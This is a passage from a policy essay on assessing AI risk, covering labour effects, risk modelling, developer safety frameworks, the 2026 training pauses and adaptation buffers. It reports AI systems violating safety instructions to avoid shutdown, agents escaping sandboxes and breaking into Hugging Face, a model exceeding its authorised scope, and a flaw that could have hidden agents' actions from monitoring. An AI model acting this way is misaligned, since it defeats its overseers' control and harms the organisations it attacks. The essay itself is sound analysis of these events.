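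Institutions also affect how much harm a lost job does. A worker who loses a job to AI is less vulnerable with generous unemployment benefits and a place on a training course than with neither. An assessor who counts only lost jobs will miss this difference. Studies from rich countries are a poor guide to the rest of the world, and the UN Panel warns that policy based on the current evidence may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

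None of this shows what will happen if AI becomes able to do most work. Roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940, which gives some reason for optimism, but the UN Panel notes that new work is not automatically good or widely available. The forecasts it reviews include one in which AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and a full-automation scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. In that scenario, workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. Employment data from 2025 and 2026 cannot rule this out, because no country has reached that level of automation.

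### What risk models can quantify

Causal risk models come largely from nuclear engineering. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large attempt to break a catastrophic failure into smaller events, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. Engineers can do this for a reactor because they know its parts and can specify most of the ways those parts fail. Nobody can specify most of the ways a general-purpose AI system could fail when millions of people use it for purposes its developer never considered.

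Governments still want numerical estimates of harm, partly because some laws define danger by the amount of damage. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a Californian law on advanced AI, which treats a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers' thresholds usually describe capabilities instead, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. To connect the two kinds of threshold, an assessor needs an estimate for every step between the uplift and the deaths.

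Researchers can already make rough estimates of the damage from cyberattacks. They have a shared catalogue of attackers' methods, some historical data and tests that resemble individual steps of an attack. They can estimate a range for each step, repeat the calculation many times with different values and report a range for annual damage. They can also use such a model to identify which step holds attackers back most, and so where a defence might help.

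Researchers have much less to work with outside cybersecurity. Jackson and colleagues find no equivalent catalogue of steps for biological or chemical attacks, manipulation or loss of control. Even in cybersecurity, experts have to judge how a benchmark score translates into an attacker's chance of success. Most models also treat attack and defence as fixed, while real attackers and defenders change their tactics, sometimes within hours. Small changes to weakly supported assumptions can greatly change the result.

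A more elaborate model can represent how the steps depend on one another, but it needs more estimates. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, a factor that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs eight estimates, one for each combination. A factor that depends on ten needs 1,024, which is more than experts could make carefully. A standard network also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders responding to an attack and attackers adapting to the response.

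Researchers cannot yet check a whole model of an AI catastrophe, but Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of it with randomised trials. The biology trial could test one link in such a model, though only for one generation of AI. A model that assumed the AI of mid-2025 made novices ten times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task would conflict with the trial's upper estimate of 2.62 times, while one that assumed 1.5 times would not.

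An assessment body could publish a modelled range for the damage from a particular kind of cyberattack if it listed the assumptions and the scenarios left out, but publishing a single figure for the probability of an AI-enabled pandemic or a permanent loss of control would be irresponsible.

### Improbable but catastrophic outcomes

Multiplying probability by severity is a first step in seeing why improbable catastrophes matter. An event that has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring each year and would kill 10 million people causes an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If its true probability is one in 100, the average is 100,000. An assessor who cannot tell these probabilities apart cannot say whether the danger is comparable to a moderate public health problem or far worse. The average also doesn't reflect that a society can learn from a harm that recurs every year but may have no chance to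 correct its mistakes after a catastrophe.

Bengio and colleagues give loss of control the longest of their eight sections on individual risks. They describe its likelihood as uncertain and its severity as potentially extreme, and report that experts disagree about whether outcomes such as human extinction are plausible. They write that for loss of control to occur, AI systems would need the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use it harmfully, and deployment in a setting that gives them the opportunity.

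This approach lets researchers look for evidence about each condition without agreeing on how likely the whole scenario is. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. The UN Panel's September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face breach partly updates that assessment, because it reported all three conditions together in a real system.

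The UN Panel's July report covers loss of control more briefly. The Panel warns that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain agency, and cites laboratory cases in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, but gives no probability or detailed scenario. Its list of open questions includes biological misuse by non-State actors but not loss of control. Although the list contains only examples, a reader could infer from this omission that the science on loss of control is more settled than the International AI Safety Report suggests.

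There are two main arguments that eight pages on loss of control is too much. First, some experts believe that AI systems will never gain the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. If they are right, those pages take space and officials' attention from fraud, abuse and other harms that already have victims. Second, if a potential harm is severe enough, even a tiny and poorly supported probability can make it outweigh every observed harm, so the ranking of risks depends on a number that nobody can check. The Irish complaint in 2024 about the interim report's negative tone reflects a related worry about balance.

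People who think assessments pay too little attention to catastrophes can point to the IPCC. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe noted that its consensus procedure exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of model projections. They expected an AI body to face similar pressure, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to give low estimates of their systems' risks. On this view, a sentence that every member can accept will probably describe the middle of the range of estimates, but governments also need to know about the upper end. Waiting for observed harm would not help either, because preparing for loss of control could take years, and Bengio and colleagues warn that substantial advance preparation may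 be necessary.

The objection about unverifiable numbers is a good reason not to rank catastrophic scenarios against observed harms on a single scale, but it doesn't justify leaving them out, because the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. Assessors can report these scenarios separately, with the conditions each would require, the evidence on each condition and the range of expert opinion. The International AI Safety Report already does much of this for loss of control. The UN Panel could do the same in its 2027 report and add loss of control to its list of open questions.

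## Assessing mitigation

Once assessors know which harms are plausible, they can ask how far existing measures make them less likely. It helps to list the measures in four layers, according to who controls them:

- Technical safeguards act on the AI system itself. For example, a classifier can screen requests to a model for signs of weapons work.
- In a risk framework, a developer sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them.
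- National and EU laws oblige developers to act and can punish those that don't.
- International agreements record what governments have promised one another. For example, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on AI safety at the Seoul summit in 2024.

Assessors then ask whether each measure exists, whether it covers the people and companies that could cause the harm, whether they follow it, and whether following it reduces the risk. Evidence usually becomes scarcer with each question. Anyone can read a published law, but checking whether companies obey it requires access to their records, and judging whether it works requires estimating what would have happened without it.

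The list should include laws written for other purposes, because some give governments power over AI that an inventory of AI laws alone would miss. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release.

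### Inputs and effects

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted more than 40 types of governance instrument. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs, such as money spent or training courses held, rather than changes in the harm or its probability. The Panel warns that governance may become symbolic without better measurement, and it plans a thematic brief on how to evaluate these instruments.

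Reports tend to include more measures of inputs than of outcomes because inputs are easier to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes growth in safety benchmarks, company policies and government safety institutes. This growth does not show that AI has become safer, and the report finds that this infrastructure is not keeping pace with the use of AI.

Suppose a law requires the makers of voice tools to check that a speaker consents to having their voice cloned. An assessor could report that 30 companies have introduced the check, which is an input. A test might show that the checks stop 95 of 100 attempts to clone a stranger's voice. This is more informative, but the effect governments care about is a fall in fraud, which neither figure measures.

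If fraud fell by 20% after a country's law on AI voice tools took effect, the drop could still be due to banks that started delaying suspicious transfers in the same months. Comparing the country with a similar one that has no such law would only partly help, because companies often sell the same voice tool in both, so the law may change the tool in both.

Nobody can count the catastrophes a safeguard has prevented, so the best substitute is usually to test how well it withstands people trying to break it. Anthropic, for example, aimed to build an internal method that would find ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with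 bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

This is better evidence than the size of a safety team. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. Also, a better way of finding weaknesses doesn't show how many remain.

### Developers' frameworks and the pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first risk framework for advanced AI in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them. A framework is good evidence of a company's stated intentions but weaker evidence of what it will do, because the company chooses the thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them and can rewrite the document.

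Anthropic used to describe its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For highly capable models, the company promises to delay development if needed, either when it has a significant lead or when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk.

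Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. An executive made the same point in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

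The revision also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the previous version, once a model could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but wrote that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

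The timing does not prove that Anthropic wanted to avoid the obligation, and the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. But someone who read only version 3.0 could easily miss how close the old threshold had been. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May, so an assessment has to name the version it judges and compare it with earlier ones.

Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of the revision and later a more positive one. They point out that the old pledge let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, and gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. The new version keeps existing safeguards and adds regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it considers the remaining risk justified. However, they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to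 deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own pledges without adding similar reports. The blogger thezvi is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments".

Candid reports help outsiders see a risk, but they don't stop a company from taking it. An assessor should therefore give Anthropic credit for greater openness but also record that its commitment to prevention is weaker. The same applies to other leading developers. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

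### The pauses of 2026

Several pauses followed within months. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical and began releasing it, limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

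The second pause began later in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported. The company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

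In November, Anthropic halted general releases of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, to January, although it no longer had a general pledge to pause. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the training delay a precaution and not a response to a particular danger, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

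These pauses are better evidence than a written pledge because the companies gave up time and probably revenue. They also suggest that pledges do not reliably predict whether a company will pause. But OpenAI stopped only after its agents had escaped, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when to resume.

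METR and Redwood Research, which both evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. An assessor can therefore report that OpenAI paused training and made repairs, but not how much safer its systems became.

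A pledge to pause would be easier to assess if it stated what triggers the pause, what work stops, what has to change before work resumes and who decides. The Future of Life Institute notes that when AI companies called for a joint pause earlier in 2026, they left most of this undefined, and that no company promised to move first.

### The AI Safety Index as a grading exercise

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of the Index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. They grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety here means preparing for extreme risks from AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

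Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
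| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The grades look more precise than they are. In the 2026 edition, OpenAI has a C in the results table but a C+ in the text. The C is consistent with the other grades, since a C+ starts at 2.3, but OpenAI's score is only 0.02 points below that threshold.

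The four highest-ranked companies all improved their scores in a year when, according to the same Index, they weakened their pledges to pause. Small differences between editions mean little because the indicators and graders changed somewhat. The average can also hide a serious gap, since a company with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would score 3.33, a B+.

Company replies to the previous edition contained little that an assessor could check. The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind promised to keep innovating on safety and that xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies".

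Other objections to the method are stronger. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that poor disclosure is hard to tell from poor practice. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. Each expert's grades are confidential, so readers can't see whether a C reflects agreement or a split between A and F.

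The Future of Life Institute is also not neutral. Its president, Max Tegmark, argued in *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* that legally binding standards are the only solution. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Neither indicator measures how well a company controls its models.

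The grades also depend on the graders' standards. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told The Independent that he wanted proof that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. Any company would probably fail by that standard, while a grader who compared them with ordinary software firms might give higher grades.

The experts' written comments may be more useful than the grades. OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment, weeks before agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face. But the Future of Life Institute had reported that external testing of OpenAI's models was finished only after they had been broadly used inside the company, so the risks during that period went largely unassessed. An assessment body could use the Index to find such gaps and then check the original documents, but it should not treat the scores as a measure of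 how much risk the companies have prevented.

### Binding and voluntary rules in late 2026

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Index suggested that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement. Part of a replacement was in place by the end of 2026.

| Measure | Legal force | Position in late 2026 | What an assessor can credit now |
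|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August | Existence and broad coverage |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | In force | Existence, and compliance where the reports allow a check |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Existence, and any changes companies have already made |
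| Illinois' SB 315 | Binding | Audits start in 2028 | Existence only |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | None | Signed on 29 September | The promise, and any steps the signatories have taken |

A company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, whereas breaking a law can bring a penalty. But a law may require very little. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU, California and the Seoul commitments call for risk assessments but largely leave the method undefined. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires "state of the art" methods, and experts don't agree on what those are. A company could therefore do a weak assessment and say it had complied, and a regulator might find it hard to prove that it hadn't.

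President Donald Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court, but an assessor could check whether each company has appointed an auditor and whether that auditor can publish criticism. Amodei has since called for more than the accord provides, including mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, according to Scripps News.

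Rules that are not yet in force should be assessed separately. In a late-2026 assessment of preparedness, the Illinois audit requirement counts as an existing rule but earns no credit for compliance or reduced risk, because nobody has carried out an audit. If companies change their behaviour before a law applies, the assessor should credit the change itself. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

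An assessor who also gives an outlook for 2028 can include the audits if the conditions for their success are clear. Legislators could amend the law first, and there may be too few qualified auditors. Anthropic wrote in February that there were no well-established organisations or procedures for the outside reviews it wanted. Plans deserve less credit than laws. Anthropic, for example, plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

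### Why coverage matters more than the average

Suppose ten developers offer equally capable models. Nine block 99% of requests for help with an attack, and the tenth blocks none. The average block rate is about 89%, but this overstates the protection because people who want to plan an attack don't choose a model at random or give up after one refusal. Nearly all of them could eventually get help from the tenth model, so the other nine developers' safeguards would do little to reduce the residual risk.

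Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, four of the nine companies in the Index, have no published safety framework. The UN Panel lists models from the first three as examples of open-weight AI, so some of the largest gaps in coverage concern models that nobody can recall after release. The law may still apply to companies without a framework. Mistral, which came last in the Index, is French and has to follow the EU's rules. A regulator could fine it for a dangerous release but couldn't retrieve the copies that people had already downloaded.

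This argument has limits. If the unprotected model is much weaker than the others, safeguards on the leading models delay the risk until it catches up. Each developer that improves its controls also removes some risk of accidents, such as its own agents escaping from a test, regardless of the safeguards at other companies. For harm to ordinary chatbot users, such as bad advice to someone considering suicide, assessors should give most weight to the products with the most users.

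The distinction also bears on Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge. The company is right that pausing would do little to prevent misuse if people could get the same help from a competitor. The argument is less convincing for accidents, because a developer that pauses training removes the risk from the model it would have trained. However, a less careful competitor may then take the lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example encourages others to race towards more powerful AI.

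For each serious form of misuse, assessors should identify the most capable model that people can obtain without effective safeguards, and report it alongside any average. If that model can already provide the dangerous help, stronger safeguards on other models will prevent few attacks, and governments will have to rely mainly on adaptation.

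## Assessing adaptation

Governments can contain a dangerous AI capability at its source only while few people can supply it, and that period tends to be short because matching a given model soon becomes cheap. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3. In 2020, the computing power to train it cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card can match what frontier models could do a year or less earlier.

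Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and any safeguards in the model may be weak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one such model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model occasionally refused hacking tasks, but that testers got round this by asking again a few times.

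Nuclear weapons have been easier to control than AI because they depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that enforcing the limits has still taken a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. No comparable bottleneck limits the copying of an AI model's files, so assessors have to judge how well a country has adapted separately from the safeguards at leading companies.

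### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of events in which a capability is developed, spreads, is used, causes an initial harm, and then leads to wider damage. Mitigation targets the capability's development and spread. Adaptation takes both as given and acts on the later stages in three ways.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails meant to trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example by keeping staff contact details off the internet or by making punishment more likely. *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails and let very few employees open sensitive files. *Remedy* limits the damage after the criminal gets in. One suggestion is to keep false documents on the company's servers, so that a thief cannot tell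 which are worth selling.

The categories also apply to harms that have little to do with computers. If AI-generated videos mislead voters, a government with robust evidence of manipulation could, in an extreme case, remedy the harm by holding the election again. This is expensive, but Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections in the past.

The framework helps people think of measures but not judge which of them work, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about the merits of their examples. The line between adaptation and mitigation is also blurred in places. For example, they list investment in making AI systems act as people wish among the defences against losing control to AI decision-makers. This changes the AI system itself, so an assessor who sorts measures by what they act on would count it as mitigation. Either choice is reasonable, as long as the assessor doesn't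 count the measure twice.

Societies also have to revise their defences as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people assess a risk, compare possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure the results, which inform the next assessment. They call a society resilient if it can go through this cycle well, so a country can have good defences today but little resilience. For example, a bank may have an excellent filter for last year's fraud but nobody assigned to notice when criminals change their methods. Assessors should therefore ask both which defences a government or company has and when it last changed one because of evidence.

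Knowing about a danger does not ensure a response. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its consequences were widely understood. They have less time to act on AI, and AI's role in a harm is often harder to trace than tobacco's.

### The cost of losing a safeguard

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much can depend on adaptation. In this example, criminals in one country try 1,000 times a year to use AI to impersonate company executives and order large payments. Safeguards on the AI systems stop 90% of these attempts, so 100 get through. Of those, 20% get past the companies' and banks' defences, so 20 frauds succeed. At $5 million each, the annual loss is $100 million.

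Now suppose that an equally capable model without effective safeguards becomes available. All 1,000 attempts reach the companies, 200 succeed, and the loss rises to $1 billion. Stronger safeguards on the other models would not reduce the loss, because the criminals no longer use those models. To bring the loss back to $100 million through defence alone, companies and banks would have to cut the success rate from 20% to 2%.

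They could also combine the three kinds of adaptation. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss per fraud would leave 500 attempts, 50 successes and a total loss of $125 million. Three moderate improvements can therefore achieve nearly as much as one very large one, and are probably easier to make.

The calculation also shows why current losses are a poor guide to what a defence is worth. While the safeguards hold, halving the success rate saves $50 million a year. Once the safeguards fail, the same improvement saves $500 million. A finance ministry that compares the cost of better defences only with this year's losses will spend too little.

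The loss in the imaginary country could be lower or higher than $1 billion. It could be lower because the criminals who got past the safeguards may have been the most skilled. If the other 900 attempts succeeded only 10% of the time, there would be 110 frauds and a loss of $550 million. It could be higher because a free and compliant model might attract many new criminals.

### Adaptation buffers

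In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, considers how much time a society has to improve its defences. She was replying to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, securing model weights and adding safeguards. She agrees that AI may make catastrophic attacks much easier, but thinks these measures would become more invasive and less effective as dangerous models came to need less computing power.

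Her argument depends on a distinction between two policy targets. Governments can try to limit who builds the most advanced models, which is fairly realistic because these models require enormous computing clusters and keep getting more expensive. They can also try to limit a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, but this gets harder every year because a model with that capability will eventually run on a laptop.

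Toner therefore proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between when a capability first appears in frontier models and when it becomes widely available. Governments would use that time to teach operators of critical infrastructure about coming attacks, build better defensive software and plan for recovery. They might prepare for biological threats by expanding disease monitoring, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as sketches and says she is not an expert in either field.

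Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability better so that defenders start sooner. In 2026, for example, Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough to repair some urgent flaws, but not to reorganise a hospital's computer systems.

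Forecasts can be wrong about when a danger will arrive. Toner thought the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had already begun in early 2025, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer found a smaller and less certain effect than experts had predicted. But disease monitoring and protective equipment also help against natural outbreaks, so preparing for this threat too early would waste little.

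People disagree about whether defenders can adapt fast enough. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, claims that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Papadatos, a critic, calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He thinks the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. Both have a point, since a good defence is easy to copy, but somebody in each hospital still has to install and maintain it.

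Toner herself also objects that several threats might arrive at once, or that a new technique might suddenly make models that are already widespread much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also limits her argument to misuse. She is much less hopeful about adapting to a loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals can use but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

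These objections show that adaptation may fail, which is a reason to delay the spread of the most dangerous capabilities where possible. It is not a reason to rely on delay instead of adapting, since delay helps only if defenders use the time to prepare.

### How long the buffer lasts

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough measure of the buffer. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

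Hacking tests are more relevant to cyberattacks than a general index is. AISI gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. Attacking one of the networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Published | Tester | What was compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months on average |
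| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the October figure does not mean that the gap has widened again. On the 32-step network, V4-Pro's lag was more than seven months, which is outside the range of four to seven months. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even then. AISI treats the results from simulated networks as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

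Other evidence suggests the real lag may be longer than the four months implied by the general index. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the index understates it by the same factor, the real lag is nearly eight months.

A lag in months also does not measure the size of the gap in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later Chinese model did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but was still far behind. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability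 that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model would match it between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon this will happen.

The buffer can also end early if a model leaks, as Meta's first Llama model did a week after the company made it available to researchers on request. For planning, an assessor might assume a buffer of four months for hacking and not count on more. Defenders without access to the leading closed models benefit less from that time because they cannot test their systems against the capabilities attackers will soon have.

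### What software defenders can finish

Mozilla's work on Firefox is the best-documented case of a defender using the buffer. Its staff repaired a first set of flaws that Anthropic had sent in February 2026, then built a system in which AI agents search the browser's code and write a test to prove each flaw. In April they shipped the 423 security fixes that the UN Panel cites, including one for a flaw that was 20 years old. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws. Mozilla repaired all 271 in a single release and rated 180 of them as high severity, which means normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them.

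A well-equipped software maker can therefore do a great deal in less than four months. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* goes further and claims that defenders can now win decisively against zero-days, flaws that attackers find before the software's maker does. That may prove true for Firefox, although Mozilla acknowledges it has not found every flaw. But more than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview. A small firm that maintains booking software for a few dozen clinics has neither.

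Repairing a software flaw protects users only once they install the repair. Epoch AI (2026) reports that notable organisations published about 1,550 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before the announcement of Mythos Preview. Each one may mean more work for the people who maintain computers, and hospitals often have to test an update before installing it on medical equipment.

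Publishing a security fix before users receive it can help attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim. Software defenders therefore have months to find old flaws before attackers get equally capable models, but perhaps only days to deliver each fix after publishing it.

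Some organisations outside the software industry could probably also make offline backups and practise restoring them in four to seven months. Replacing old equipment, training specialists or building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly takes years. Governments can't wait until a frontier model has the capability before starting measures like these, so they have to rely on forecasts.

### Indicators and the data behind them

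Assessors need figures that would change if a country became better at withstanding harm. The most useful ones measure how quickly or completely people respond.

| Sector | Indicator | International data |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Days from the release of a fix until most users have installed it | Public registers list flaws worldwide, but installation times come mainly from security companies' customers |
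| Hospitals and other essential services | Hours to restore service after an attack or a drill | The ITU compares countries' laws and response teams, but there seems to be no global record of recovery times |
| Banking | Share of stolen money that victims recover, and how soon | European authorities and some countries publish figures on losses, with differing definitions |
| Employment | Share of displaced workers in comparable jobs a year after retraining | The OECD collects data on spending and participation, mainly for richer countries, but less on results |
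| Public health | Days from the first case of an outbreak to its detection | Nearly all countries report on their surveillance capacity to the World Health Organization, but detection times exist only for some outbreaks |

Of these sectors, only public health has regular official data from almost every country, and those data are largely governments' assessments of themselves. For the other sectors, an assessment body could start with the countries that publish figures and state that the rest are unknown.

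Assessors can use these indicators without proving that AI caused an attack or a lost job. This is an advantage because a hospital that can restore its records in a day is better protected whether or not the attacker used AI. Assessors can also compare the figures with the speed of the threat. If attackers can use a published fix to build a working attack within days, a country where most hospitals take two months to install fixes is unprepared.

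Spending is easier to count but less informative. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, but nobody seems to have produced an equivalent figure for AI.

### Countries with little capacity to adapt

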